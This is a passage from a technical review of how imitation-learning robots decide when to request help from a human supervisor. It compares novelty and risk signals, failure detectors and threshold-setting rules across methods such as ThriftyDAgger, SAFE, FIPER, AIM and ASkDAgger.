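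The probability of an accident and the probability of missing the goal can be very different. A wedged ring may break nothing, so its constraint-based risk could be zero even though the robot has no chance of finishing. Fleet-DAgger's definition of a constraint also covers states from which the robot can make no further progress, such as a car stuck at the side of the road. But someone then has to write a test that recognises being stuck, whereas ThriftyDAgger needs only a test for success.

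Constraints are the better choice for tasks without a goal state. A humanoid that has to keep walking has no goal state to reach, but it is easy to check whether it has fallen. Because ThriftyDAgger needs a goal state, Hoque and colleagues were able to test a fleet version of it only on the task where a robot hand handles a cube.

### A failure score from the policy's own features

Both kinds of Q-function need training for each task. This is a problem for vision-language-action models, large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and can attempt many tasks, including ones not in their training data. *SAFE* (2025) proposes a single failure detector for all of a model's tasks. The detector's input is the numbers in the model's last layer, just before the model converts them into an action.

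The idea came from plotting these features for one model on ten simulated household tasks. When the model was failing, its features tended to fall in the same region, whatever the task. In one attempt, they entered this region only after the robot dropped a pot.

The detector is a small network that learns from complete attempts, each with one label: y = 1 for failure and y = 0 for success. Nobody has to mark the moment when an attempt went wrong. There are two versions, and both produce a score s_t at each step:

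- The first computes a number between 0 and 1 from the current features and adds it to a running total. Training pushes the total up in failed attempts and down in successful ones.
- The second uses an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. Its score stays between 0 and 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy, −[ y · log(s_t) + (1 − y) · log(1 − s_t) ], at every step.

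The LSTM's score is close to risk as defined for ThriftyDAgger. Cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the share of failures among attempts that look the same up to that point, so a well-trained LSTM estimates the probability that the attempt will fail. But that share depends on the mix of successes and failures in the training data. In the real-robot experiments, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, so the score would need to be corrected for a robot that usually succeeds. The running total, which is not a probability, can only rise, even in a successful attempt, so it needs a threshold that changes over time.

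SAFE sets this threshold by applying conformal prediction, a statistical method, to the scores of past successful attempts. If future attempts resemble those, a successful one will trigger a false alarm with probability at most α, which the user chooses. The method does not limit how many failures the detector misses. SAFE also calibrated the threshold on tasks the detector had seen and then applied it to new ones, where the guarantee need not hold.

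SAFE measures how well its scores separate failures from successes by the probability that a random failed attempt has a higher peak score than a random successful one. Guessing would give 50%. In simulation, SAFE's two versions averaged 77% and 78% on new tasks. logpZO, adapted to the same features, reached 71%, as did the variance among ten actions sampled from the policy. The best alternative, at 74%, measured whether the current features were closer to those of past failures or past successes. On tasks used to train the detector, this comparison did almost as well as SAFE (81% against 82%). Much of the benefit may therefore come from the features and the examples of failure, with the learned detector adding most on new tasks.

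The detector could sometimes raise an alarm before the point where a person thought the robot had failed or needed help. In the paper's real-robot examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

Like the novelty scores, SAFE's score is specific to one version of the policy. Li and colleagues used it for interactive learning, and after every round of policy training they collected 50 new attempts to retrain the detector and reset its threshold.

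### Watching for lost or stalled progress

Li and colleagues avoid this retraining in Reward-DAgger by using a gate that takes no information from the policy. The gate relies on a progress estimate, φ, between 0 and 1, which a general-purpose model called Robometer-4B computes from the robot's camera images and the written instruction. The estimate should fall when the robot drops an object and level off when it keeps missing its grasp.

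The gate looks for these two patterns over different lengths of time. It measures the trend in each window by Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the estimates with the order in which they arrived. It is +1 if every estimate is higher than the last, −1 if every estimate is lower, and around 0 if there is no consistent trend. With the settings that Li and colleagues used in all their policy-training experiments, the robot asks for help if:

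(ρ_short < −0.9 and Δ ≥ 0.05) or ρ_long < 0

The short window contains the last 75 estimates and the long one the last 225. Δ is the highest estimate in the short window minus the current one. It is needed because ρ, a rank correlation, ignores the size of a change. ρ would be −1 whether the estimates fell steadily from 0.600 to 0.596 or from 0.6 to 0.3, but only the second fall is large enough to trigger a request.

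The threshold of −0.9 is strict, because under the formula a single clean drop from one constant level to another gives a correlation no lower than about −0.87, wherever in the window it occurs. The short window therefore detects a decline that lasts for much of the window, while an instant drop may not be detected until the long window responds. In practice, the estimate may well decline over many camera frames as an object falls or rolls away.

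To find out whether the gate needed both windows, Li and colleagues removed each in turn. They compared how early the complete gate, the two single-window versions and a simpler gate with a fixed progress threshold triggered on four simulated tasks, at four required levels of accuracy. The complete gate was earliest or tied for earliest in 11 of the 16 comparisons. In the other five, it was later than the best alternative by at most about 2% of the episode's maximum length. The short window alone never reached a balanced accuracy of 95% on three of the four tasks. The long window alone reached it on all of them, but usually triggered later than the complete gate. Some of that advantage may come from the complete gate having five adjustable settings, while the long window alone has two.

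The windows also give the gate memory, which ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate lacks. The gate can detect a wedged ring even if no single image looks hopeless, because the estimate it tracks stops rising. But it can't detect a plateau until the long window is full, which takes about 11 seconds at the simulated tasks' rate of 20 steps per second.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method reacts to failures instead of anticipating them. Even if a robot's policy jams the ring every time, the robot makes good progress towards the cylinder until the ring jams. An accurate Q-function would give a high risk before contact, while the supervisor could still prevent the mistake. The delay matters most when a failure is dangerous or hard to undo. Li and colleagues propose adding a world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions, so the gate could check for trouble before the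 robot moves.

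## Why is neither signal enough alone?

A robot can fail in a familiar state and succeed in a novel one. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of state:

| Kind of state | Example from peg insertion | Novelty | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, likely to succeed | The gripper carries a level ring through open air towards the cylinder | Low | Low |
| Familiar, likely to fail | The ring is just above the cylinder and slightly off centre, where the policy tends to jam it | Low | High |
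| Novel, likely to succeed | The arm has swung wider than in any demonstration, but the ring is level and nothing is in the way | High | Low, if the estimate is accurate |
| Novel, likely to fail | The ring has slipped and hangs from one edge | High | High, if the estimate is accurate |

A gate that used only novelty would miss the off-centre ring and request unnecessary help with the wide swing. A gate that used only risk would handle all four cases correctly if its risk estimates were accurate, but those estimates are least reliable in novel states.

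*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the same two mismatches for image classifiers. It studies monitors, programs that reject a network's output when it seems unsafe, and argues against judging them by how well they detect novel inputs. In one example, a network labelled 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 80.4% after the researchers brightened them. A monitor that rejected every brightened image as novel would reject about four correct answers for each wrong one. If it accepted every ordinary image, it would also accept the network's wrong answers on 6.3% of them.

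Guérin and colleagues also point out that novelty depends only on the task and the training data, while errors depend on the particular network. In the ring example, the state above the cylinder is familiar from the start, but it becomes safe once the policy learns to centre the ring.

### Bottlenecks look familiar

Novelty is low at a bottleneck because every demonstration passes through it. Hoque and colleagues argue that novelty is not enough because it doesn't measure how precise an action has to be. Their examples of actions that need precision include moving an eating utensil close to someone's mouth and placing an object on a shelf without disturbing the things around it.

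Suppose the sideways movements that the five networks propose have a standard deviation of 2 mm, both halfway across the table and just above the cylinder. The novelty score is then the same in both places, even though the arm could be 30 mm off on its way across without any harm, while the ring might clear the cylinder by only 1 mm. A threshold low enough to trigger a request above the cylinder would also trigger one for much of the journey. More demonstrations would probably reduce the disagreement, but the score would still not account for the clearance.

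In EnsembleDAgger, Menda and colleagues assumed that a supervisor keeps a margin from danger, so that unfamiliar states are likely to be closer to failure than familiar ones. This is reasonable for a robot moving beside a wall, which a careful supervisor would avoid approaching, but it fails in peg insertion, where the supervisor has to bring the ring within millimetres of the cylinder every time. Menda and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that some tasks have bottlenecks where the supervisor must often pass close to unsafe states.

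### Risk estimates can be guesses

An accurate risk estimate would catch the off-centre ring. The slipped ring is harder to catch because the Q-function is learned from data too, and that data may include nothing similar. The Q-function still outputs a number between 0 and 1, which doesn't indicate whether the training data included similar states. If many attempts succeeded from the gripper's current position, the network might give the slipped ring a 95% chance of success. Hoque and colleagues therefore say that the estimate is trustworthy only near the states in its training data.

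Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, dealt with the same problem in a different estimate. Their learner chooses from a short list of actions using a classifier, which also reports its confidence in the choice. Suppose the demonstrated states form a doughnut around an empty region. Many classifiers would be most confident in the middle of the hole, far from any demonstration. Chernova and Veloso added a separate test of distance, so the learner acts alone only if:

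confidence > τ_conf and distance to the nearest demonstration < τ_dist

The threshold τ_dist is three times the average distance between a demonstrated state and its nearest neighbour. If either test fails, the learner asks the teacher what to do.

Confidence differs from risk because it measures whether one action clearly fits the demonstrations, and that action can still be a bad one. Chernova and Veloso tested their method in a driving simulator, where a car had to weave through slower highway traffic. The car stopped asking for help after 504 demonstrations, but it still spent 1.9% of its time in contact with other cars, typically after merging too close to one. These merges passed both tests. The collisions stopped only when the teacher also watched the car and corrected its mistakes. Like the off-centre ring, these are failures in states that seem familiar, and a risk estimate is supposed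 to catch them without a person watching.

### ThriftyDAgger's rule

ThriftyDAgger combines the signals in the same way. While the robot is in control, it asks for help if:

Novelty(s) > δ_h or Risk(s) > β_h

Here δ_h and β_h are the two thresholds. Although the formula treats the signals alike, they have different roles in the reasoning behind it. If novelty is high, the robot asks for help whatever the risk estimate is, so wrongly predicting success for the slipped ring cannot prevent the request. Risk affects the decision only when novelty is low, which is where Hoque and colleagues consider the estimate trustworthy.

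This division makes sense given the data behind each signal. The ensemble learns only from the supervisor's data, while the Q-function, according to the fuller of the paper's two accounts, also learns from the robot's own attempts. A state close to the supervisor's data is therefore close to some of the Q-function's data, but a state close to the Q-function's data may be far from the supervisor's. If the robot has dropped the ring in the same way 20 times and the supervisor never has, the Q-function may be fairly accurate there, but the novelty score should still be high. The robot then requests help, which seems right because it has no example of how to recover.

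The protection depends on the accuracy of the novelty score. If the five networks agree in a state unlike any demonstration, the gate relies on the Q-function where its estimates may be unreliable. The rule also cannot exempt a novel state for being harmless, so the wide swing always leads to a request if its novelty is above the threshold.

### Why not predict the difference in actions?

The action discrepancy that SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger predict can be large when it is harmless and small when it ruins a grasp. Hoque and colleagues therefore argue that it is a flawed measure of risk even if the predictions are perfect. Ensemble variance has the same weakness, since it does not measure how a difference in actions will affect the task either.

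An experiment by Menda and colleagues supports the objection. Their learner had to balance an inverted pendulum, a simulated rod that falls over without constant correction. They compared a gate based on ensemble variance with one based on action discrepancy, with thresholds set so that both let the learner act in the same share of all possible states. The variance gate mostly let it act near states in the training data. The discrepancy gate let it act in scattered regions, many of them dangerous, where its action happened to match the supervisor's. Prediction error cannot explain this result, because the supervisor was a formula and the gate could use the true discrepancy. But the pendulum has no bottleneck, so the comparison shows only that agreement on one action is weak evidence of safety.

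### Would a perfect risk estimate be enough?

If the robot knew its exact probability of success in every state, it would not need novelty to prevent failures. It would ask for help with the off-centre ring and the slipped one, and would carry on through the wide swing. Guérin and colleagues similarly argue that monitors should aim to detect the network's errors, for which novelty is a proxy.

The case for using both signals depends partly on risk estimates being imperfect. That is a safe assumption for now, because the Q-function has little data and its loss only slowly lowers the value of a dead end. As risk estimates improve, however, novelty should matter less, and a robot with thousands of recorded failures may gain little from the novelty signal.

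Novelty might also help find states where the supervisor's actions would teach the robot something. A robot that could still finish its task after a wide swing might learn a better way to recover from it. Even a perfect risk estimate would not identify such states, because it measures the robot's chance of finishing, not what the robot could learn.

The driving experiment gives some reason to doubt the value of these extra labels. When Chernova and Veloso combined the car's own requests with the teacher's corrections, the car needed 703 demonstrations to learn to drive without collisions, compared with 547 with corrections alone. They attribute the difference to requests in states where the car would have acted correctly anyway, so the teacher's answer raised its confidence without changing its behaviour. But the requests did reduce collisions during training, from 278 with corrections alone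 to 188.

This evidence favours asking for help as a precaution over asking as a way to learn faster. The evidence is limited because one of the researchers was the only teacher and many of the requests came from low confidence rather than distance. When giving only corrections, the teacher also had to watch the whole time, which robot-gated methods are meant to avoid.

### "Either" or "both"

An "either" rule catches more failures than one signal alone, but it also adds false alarms. A "both" rule, which asks for help only when the two signals are high together, does the reverse. Suppose each signal catches 70% of the attempts that would fail and needlessly flags 20% of those that would succeed. If the signals err independently:

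- An "either" rule catches 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% of failures and flags 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of successes.
- A "both" rule catches 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of failures and flags 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of successes.

Real signals are rarely independent. If novelty and risk always rose together, both rules would perform exactly like a single signal.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, chose the "both" rule. Their system, FIPER, predicts failures of diffusion and flow matching policies from two scores:

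1. The observation score measures novelty. One network with fixed random weights converts features of the observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list on successful attempts. The second network's error tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations.
2. The action score measures uncertainty. The policy generates many possible action sequences for the same observation, and FIPER computes the entropy of the actions at each future step. A policy with two clear options, such as going left or right, should score lower than one whose actions are spread everywhere.

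FIPER adds up its novelty and action-uncertainty scores separately over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues reason that a policy can cope with some novel observations, and that its actions can be briefly uncertain even in a successful attempt.

The "both" rule, which raises an alarm only when both scores are high, also keeps a statistical guarantee on false alarms. If each score wrongly flags at most 5% of successful attempts in familiar conditions, the "both" rule also wrongly flags at most 5%. An "either" rule could wrongly flag up to 10%.

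They tested both rules on three simulated tasks and two real ones, with three ways of setting the thresholds. These are the averages over the five tasks:

| Threshold | "Both": failures caught | "Both": successes flagged | "Either": failures caught | "Either": successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |
| Varies over time, calibrated on whole attempts | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
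| Varies over time, calibrated at each step | 91% | 35% | 100% | 95% |

With thresholds calibrated at each step, the "either" rule flagged nearly every attempt, so catching every failure is weak evidence that it can tell failures from successes. It did much better with a constant threshold, reaching a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 78% for the best "both" rule. Each rule used the same range of calibration settings, and stricter thresholds might have narrowed the gap for the "either" rule. With constant thresholds, the "either" rule also detected failures sooner, after 20% of the maximum episode length on average, compared with 45% for the "both" rule. Römer and colleagues recommend the "either" rule where a failure could endanger people or damage something expensive.

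The benefit of requiring both scores varied by task. On the three simulated tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy was within about a percentage point of that of the action score alone. Most of the improvement came from a task in which a real robot pushed a chair, where accuracy rose from 80% with either score alone to 96% with both. That task had only ten successful attempts for calibration, so a second score may have helped compensate for poorly set thresholds.

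These results do not imply that ThriftyDAgger should switch to a "both" rule, because its two signals are meant to catch different failures. Under that rule, the off-centre ring would never trigger a request because its novelty is low, and a wrong risk estimate could block a request about the slipped ring. FIPER's action score measures uncertainty, not the probability of failure. Its two scores are meant to be signs of the same failure, so requiring both removes false alarms and loses few real ones.

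The two designs therefore depend on different views of how robots fail. FIPER's results suggest that failing robots usually do reach unfamiliar states. The tests partly favoured this result, since the researchers provoked failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope. But the observation score was also higher, on average, in failed attempts under familiar conditions than in successful attempts under changed conditions. This is probably because a robot that has started to fail soon leaves the states that successful attempts pass through. The ring above the cylinder looks familiar, but it may not once it has jammed at an angle. Novelty may therefore detect many bottleneck failures, but later than a good risk estimate would.

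During learning, EnsembleDAgger has the supervisor act if either the variance or the action discrepancy is too high. On a simulated two-legged runner, Menda and colleagues found that this rule always improved the score of the learner and supervisor working together, compared with either test alone. The extra help made training safer but did not reliably produce a better policy. The learner's own score was slightly better than with the variance test alone at only one of the five settings they tried.

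A gate can also catch more failures by lowering the threshold on a single signal. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose what share of failures the gate should catch and adjusts an uncertainty threshold to match. To find out which plans would have failed, the robot shows the teacher its plan whenever it asks for help, and it sometimes asks at random.

Moving a threshold cannot change how a signal ranks states. If the off-centre ring scores lower on novelty than most harmless states, any novelty threshold low enough to catch it will also trigger requests for help in all of those harmless states. A second signal is worth adding when it ranks such failures highly.

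### One signal trained on disagreement

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* proposes a gate, AIM, that relies on a single learned signal. AIM trains a network Q(s, a) to be high when a supervisor would want to step in. In spite of its name, this Q-function does not estimate the probability of success. The first part of its loss uses states where the supervisor has acted:

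Loss_1 = E[ (Q(s, a_h) + 1)² ] + E[ d · (Q(s, a_r) − 1)² ]

Here a_h is the supervisor's action and a_r is the one the robot's current policy would take. The factor d is 1 if the squared distance between them exceeds a limit ε, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the supervisor nudges the ring left before lowering it, while the robot would lower it immediately. Training pushes the value of the nudge towards −1 and the value of lowering towards +1. If the robot later learns to nudge the ring too, the +1 target disappears, and the value of the robot's action should also fall towards −1 because that action is now close to the supervisor's.

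These labels exist only where the supervisor has acted. The second part of the loss spreads the values to other states, using transitions from both the supervisor and the robot:

Loss_2 = E[ ( Q(s_t, a_t) − γ · max_a Q′(s_t+1, a) )² ]

Q′ is a copy of the network that updates more slowly, and γ is 0.99. A high value at one state raises the values of the states that lead to it, so the robot can ask for help before it reaches the point of disagreement. If this term acted alone, a value of 1 would shrink to about 0.61 50 steps earlier. In the MetaDrive driving tests, removing this term reduced the success rate from 82% to 57%.

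The paper gives two main reasons why this signal should be enough. First, ensemble variance can miss repeated mistakes in familiar states, while AIM's training keeps raising the signal's value as long as the robot's action differs from the supervisor's. Second, the value falls as the robot improves, so requests should become rarer without a separate measure of novelty.

This is a good argument against using variance alone, and AIM should catch repeated mistakes at a bottleneck. But the paper treats ThriftyDAgger as an uncertainty-based method and does not discuss its risk estimate, which is meant to catch the same mistakes. AIM is also open to Hoque and colleagues' objection to SafeDAgger, because AIM's labels depend on action discrepancy. It uses the same limit ε everywhere, so a harmless detour through open air can get the same +1 label as a bad move above the cylinder. This may matter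 less in heavy traffic, where a difference in steering is more often dangerous.

AIM's network also has to extrapolate in states unlike any in its training data. The second loss term spreads values only along transitions that the robot or supervisor has made. If the ring slips in a way that neither has encountered, AIM's training doesn't ensure a high value, and the gate has no separate novelty test to trigger a request for help.

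## How does a limit on human time become a rule for asking?

ThriftyDAgger has two entry thresholds, δ_h for novelty and β_h for risk. They are awkward to set by hand because a variance of 0.03 means little by itself, and its meaning changes with the task and with every round of training. Hoque and colleagues instead let the user choose one number, α_h, the share of time steps at which the robot should ask for help. The method then computes both thresholds from the states the robot has already visited.

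The limit, α_h, controls how often the robot interrupts the supervisor, not how long the supervisor then spends helping. Hoque and colleagues argue that limiting interruptions is enough when switching attention to the robot burdens the supervisor far more than helping does. In peg insertion, they set α_h to 1% and the robot made 84 requests, but the supervisor was in control for about 42% of the steps because the conditions for returning control were strict.

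### From one rate to two thresholds

Suppose the robot has visited 1,000 states and the user has chosen a rate of 1%. The calculation goes like this:

1. Compute the novelty of all 1,000 states and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Set δ_h to the eleventh-highest score, so that exactly ten states exceed it.
3. Sort the same states by risk and set β_h to the eleventh-highest value.

If those two values are 0.04 and 0.62, the robot will ask for help whenever novelty is above 0.04 or risk is above 0.62. Each threshold is the (1 − α_h)-quantile of its signal. Only the ranking of the states matters, so novelty can be a variance and risk a probability.

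For the same reason, the rule fixes how many states exceed the threshold, but not whether they are the states where the robot needs help. Gao and colleagues note that the method's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of both estimates. Even with accurate estimates, a robot that performs badly can be left without help. If an early policy spends 250 of its 1,000 steps with the ring wedged against the cylinder, a 1% rate sets the risk threshold so high that only about the ten riskiest of those steps reach it. The robot could then be hopelessly stuck in a state that falls just below the threshold.

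### Up to twice the chosen rate

Novelty and risk each pick out ten states in this example. If they pick the same ten, the robot asks in 1% of states. If they have none in common, it asks in 2%. In general:

request rate = novelty rate + risk rate − rate at which both are high

Two independent signals would give 1.99%. The better the signals complement each other, the closer the total comes to double what the user chose.

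In the peg insertion run, Hoque and colleagues report 1.15% novelty switches and 0.79% risk switches, and describe both as roughly within the 1% budget. That is fair for each signal, but the two rates add up to 1.94%. The robot made 84 requests in the 5,847 steps under its control, a total rate of 1.44%. These figures agree if the percentages are shares of those same steps and a request with both signals high counts towards both. About 67 requests would then have had high novelty and 46 high risk, with 29 in both groups. With only one signal, the method stayed close to the 1% budget, asking in 0.96% of robot steps with novelty alone and 0.81% with risk alone.

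A user who wants a firmer limit could give each signal half the budget. At 0.5% each, the thresholds would select between 0.5% and 1% of the recorded states. The shares can also be unequal. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* set ThriftyDAgger's shares to 5% for novelty and 1% for risk when comparing it with its own gate, AIM, so the thresholds could select between 5% and 6% of the states.

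### What happens as the robot improves

ThriftyDAgger recomputes its entry thresholds after every episode, so a fixed share of the recorded states stays above them however good the robot has become. If that share is 1%, a robot that has stopped failing still has a riskiest 1% of states, and the new risk threshold sits just below them even if their risk is only 0.03. Luijkx and colleagues object that this makes the rate of requests "independent of novice performance", where the novice is the robot.

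New episodes may trigger fewer requests if states from the robot's early attempts, which remain in the record, still score high and use up part of the 1%. But the results after training show no sign of a decline. In 20 peg-insertion trials where the trained robot could still ask for help, it made 27 requests in 1,696 steps of its own control, or 1.6%, a slightly higher rate than during training.

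Hoque and colleagues suggest that users could change α_h over time, for example by lowering it at night, when fewer operators are available, or after deployment, when the policy is usually better. This would work, but someone would have to judge how good the robot has become without any help from the quantile rule.

AIM also sets its threshold by a quantile. The robot asks for help when a learned signal exceeds the threshold β, chosen so that the signal exceeds it in only 5% of the states in the robot's own data. According to the paper, requests should decline because the signal falls as the robot learns to act like the supervisor.

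That argument is incomplete because the threshold falls too. If every value in the record fell by the same amount, the same 5% of states would lie above the new threshold. Requests decline only if the robot's recent states score lower than the older ones in the record or the threshold lags behind the falling values, both of which are possible. According to the paper's description, the threshold changes only after a demonstration from the supervisor, so it would stay fixed between demonstrations, but the pseudocode updates it after every step the robot takes.

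On a simple simulated road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM's requests declined. After 2,000 training steps, the car requested help only near the obstacles, and by 4,000 steps it no longer requested any, while a car using ThriftyDAgger still did so near both obstacles. The evidence from the full driving task is weaker. AIM's supervisor intervened less often than ThriftyDAgger's during the first 4,000 steps, but over the whole run supplied 24% of the training data, compared with 21% for ThriftyDAgger, so the early difference doesn't seem to have lasted. In a grid world where the agent had to find its way through a series of doors, the supervisor supplied 9% of the data for AIM and 27% for ThriftyDAgger.

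### Adjusting the threshold from the supervisor's answers

Luijkx and colleagues' ASkDAgger replaces the rate with a target for how well the gate performs. Their robot chooses among ready-made skills, such as picking up and placing an object. When it asks for help, the teacher either approves its plan or rejects it and demonstrates a correct one. The robot also asks at random with a fixed probability p, so it gets some feedback on plans it was confident in.

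The user sets a target for one of three quantities:

- Sensitivity is the share of bad plans that the robot asks about.
- Specificity is the share of good plans that the robot carries out without asking.
- The system success rate is the share of all plans that succeed, including those that the teacher corrects.

Suppose 20 of the robot's last 100 plans would have failed. With a sensitivity target of 90%, the threshold is set so that the robot asks for help with 18 of those 20, however many requests that takes in total. With a request rate of 1%, the robot would ask for help with only one of the 100 plans and catch at most one failure.

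The difficulty is that the robot doesn't know which plans would have failed among those it never asked about. For a sensitivity target, ASkDAgger deals with this as follows:

1. Take the most recent plans, going back far enough to include a minimum number of known failures (15 in the simulated robot experiments).
2. Adjust the older uncertainty scores, because uncertainty tends to fall as training proceeds. The method fits a straight line to uncertainty against the number of policy updates and shifts each old score to the level expected now.
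3. Fit a logistic curve, which gives the probability of failure at each level of uncertainty.
4. For each plan without an answer from the teacher, draw a label at random using that probability.
5. Find the threshold that would meet the target on the real and drawn labels together.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several times and use the median threshold.

Step 5 also allows for the random requests. If the threshold alone catches a share σ of the failures, random requests catch a share p of the rest:

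total sensitivity = σ + p · (1 − σ)

With p at 20% and a target sensitivity of 90%, the threshold itself needs a sensitivity of only 87.5%. Random requests also keep overall sensitivity from falling below p and overall specificity from rising above 1 − p.

The success target ties requests to the robot's skill most directly. While the robot's own success rate is below the target, the threshold drops until the teacher's corrections bring the overall success rate up to the target. Once the robot can meet the target alone, it makes only the random requests.

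Luijkx and colleagues tested the gate most thoroughly on handwritten digits. A network classified 60,000 images in batches of 128 and could request the correct label for any image, with p at 10%. They tried nine targets for each of the three quantities and ran each target ten times. The table shows some of the results for sensitivity, averaged over all of training. Its last column is calculated from the paper's figures for sensitivity and for sensitivity and specificity combined.

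| Target sensitivity | Wrong answers queried | Correct answers queried |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 70% | 70% | 27% |
| 90% | 90% | 45% |

The gate met all nine sensitivity targets to within a percentage point. Most of this accuracy depended on the drawn labels. Without them, a target of 90% gave a sensitivity of only 63%, because nearly all the labels came from images with high uncertainty and the threshold ended up too high. Leaving out the adjustment of old scores had a smaller effect, giving a sensitivity of 88%.

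But meeting the target could require many unnecessary requests. To catch 90% of its errors, the network also requested help on nearly half the images it would have classified correctly. The uncertainty score, not the threshold, causes these extra requests. Digits are also an easy test in one respect, because a wrong answer doesn't change which image comes next, whereas a robot's mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states.

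The robot experiments used a sensitivity target of 90% and random requests at 20%. In simulation, agents learned four tabletop tasks, such as packing named objects into a box, from images and written instructions. Each task had ten agents, with 300 demonstrations per agent. A real arm learned to insert coloured bolts into a model engine over 150 demonstrations. Luijkx and colleagues found that sensitivity stayed close to the target in all tasks, and that the real system kept a high success rate while the policy was still learning.

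ASkDAgger also needed far fewer demonstrations from the teacher than its competitors, including a baseline with the same gate, so the gate doesn't explain the saving. The saving came from treating approved plans as new training examples and reusing some rejected plans as examples of a different instruction. How much human time this saves depends on how long each kind of answer takes. In one 45-minute recording of the engine task, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds on average and demonstrating a correct one took 7.0. If all answers took the same time, ASkDAgger would have required the most teacher time during training of the methods compared.

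ASkDAgger assumes that a teacher can look at a plan and judge whether it will work. That is reasonable for a plan like "put the red bolt in hole 4", but peg insertion takes about a hundred actions, each a small movement that is rarely right or wrong by itself. Luijkx and colleagues therefore recommend the method for choosing among skills rather than for low-level control.

Its success target also assumes that the teacher is always right. *When and What to Teach* (2026), which studies AI agents that operate websites, doesn't make that assumption. Its gate uses past outcomes to estimate whether the teacher could fix the current failure, so the agent can avoid using its budget on requests that wouldn't help.

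### Do conformal guarantees survive a changing policy?

Conformal prediction, the statistical method that SAFE uses to limit false alarms, can also set a threshold for requests. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, use it in a method called CRSAIL. Their novelty score is the distance from a state to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the expert's data. They run the first cloned policy, score the N states it visits, and set the threshold to the score at this position, counting from the lowest:

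m = (N + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

For 1,000 states and an α of 1%, m is 991, so nine states lie above the threshold. ThriftyDAgger's rule would leave ten above it. The correction guarantees that a new state will exceed the threshold with probability at most α if it is exchangeable with the calibration states, meaning that every ordering of the old and new states is equally likely.

Training breaks this condition because the robot visits different states as its policy changes. Even under a fixed policy, the condition would fail because each state resembles the one before it. Firouzkouhi and colleagues therefore call the guarantee an idealised reference. Recalibrating with each new policy could restore some of its validity, but they found that this largely stopped the request rate from falling as the robot learned, so they calibrate once and keep the threshold fixed. New expert data can only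 shorten the distances to the nearest examples, so a robot that stays in familiar states asks for help less often over time.

Their experiments on three simulated tasks show how much the actual rate can differ from the nominal one. The table gives the number of labels each method requested as a share of the number requested by DAgger, which asked for a label at every state.

| Task | CRSAIL: α | CRSAIL: states labelled | ThriftyDAgger: target rate | ThriftyDAgger: states labelled |
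|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 93% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Pushing a cylinder to a target | 93% | 28% | 40% | 65% |
| Hopping on one leg | 95% | 37% | 25% | 28% |

Allowing for rounding, ThriftyDAgger stayed between its target and twice its target, though these counts probably include every action the expert supplied during an intervention. CRSAIL's α of 93% applies only to the first policy, and the rate then dropped a long way. It dropped least in the hopping task, where the expert usually falls after a few hops, so closeness to the expert's data is a weaker sign that the robot is doing well. CRSAIL also sends its questions after the episode has ended, which is convenient for the expert but means that a request can't prevent a failure in that episode.

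A different kind of guarantee does survive changes in the policy. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, put an interval around the robot's proposed action and adjust its width whenever the expert supplies the correct one. Their method, ConformalDAgger, asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. The update for the width q is:

q_t+1 = q_t + (γ / p_t) · (err_t − α) · obs_t

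Here obs_t is 1 if the expert gives an action at step t and 0 otherwise, so the width changes only when the expert gives an action. err_t is 1 if that action falls outside the interval and 0 if it falls inside. With α at 10%, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it, and the two balance out when one action in ten is a miss. The step size γ controls how fast the width changes. Dividing by p_t, the probability that the expert gives an action at that step, compensates for the steps without one. If the expert gives an action a fifth of the time, each action counts five times as much.

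The guarantee is that the share of misses approaches α in the long run. It holds for any sequence of states and expert actions, so retraining the policy doesn't invalidate it. For a constant step size, the bound simplifies to:

| share of misses − α | ≤ (B/γ + 1/p_min) / T

B is the largest possible error, p_min is the lowest probability of getting an answer, and T is the number of steps. The bound holds on average over which answers arrive, so an unlucky run can exceed it. If B is ten times γ and the expert answers at least 20% of the time, the gap after 200 steps is at most 7.5 percentage points. If p_min is only 2%, the bound rises to 30 points, which is nearly useless for an α of 10%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are short and that the gap can be large when feedback is rare. Their method resets the interval at the start of each deployment episode, which restarts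 the step count.

Even a tight bound would not limit the number of requests or failures. The user still has to choose how wide an interval should trigger a request. And because the guarantee covers the average over all steps, the misses can fall anywhere. In a 100-step attempt at peg insertion, a 10% miss rate would allow ten misses in a row just as the ring reaches the cylinder.

The updates do help the method respond quickly when the expert's behaviour changes. Zhao and colleagues simulated an arm that carried a cup to a goal, and moved the expert's preferred goal partway through training. Before the change, the expert was in control about 20% of the time, the rate at which the simulation made the expert step in unprompted. Afterward, this rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger but only 30% with EnsembleDAgger, whose networks all still predicted movement toward the old goal. When the researchers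 changed the arm's starting position instead, the two methods performed about equally well.

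## When should the person hand control back, and what does this cost them?

Once the supervisor has taken over, the gate needs a rule for ending the intervention. If control returns too early, the ring may still be off centre and the robot soon has to request help again. If it returns too late, the supervisor does work the robot could have done alone. ThriftyDAgger applies its rule, the exit criterion, after every action the supervisor takes.

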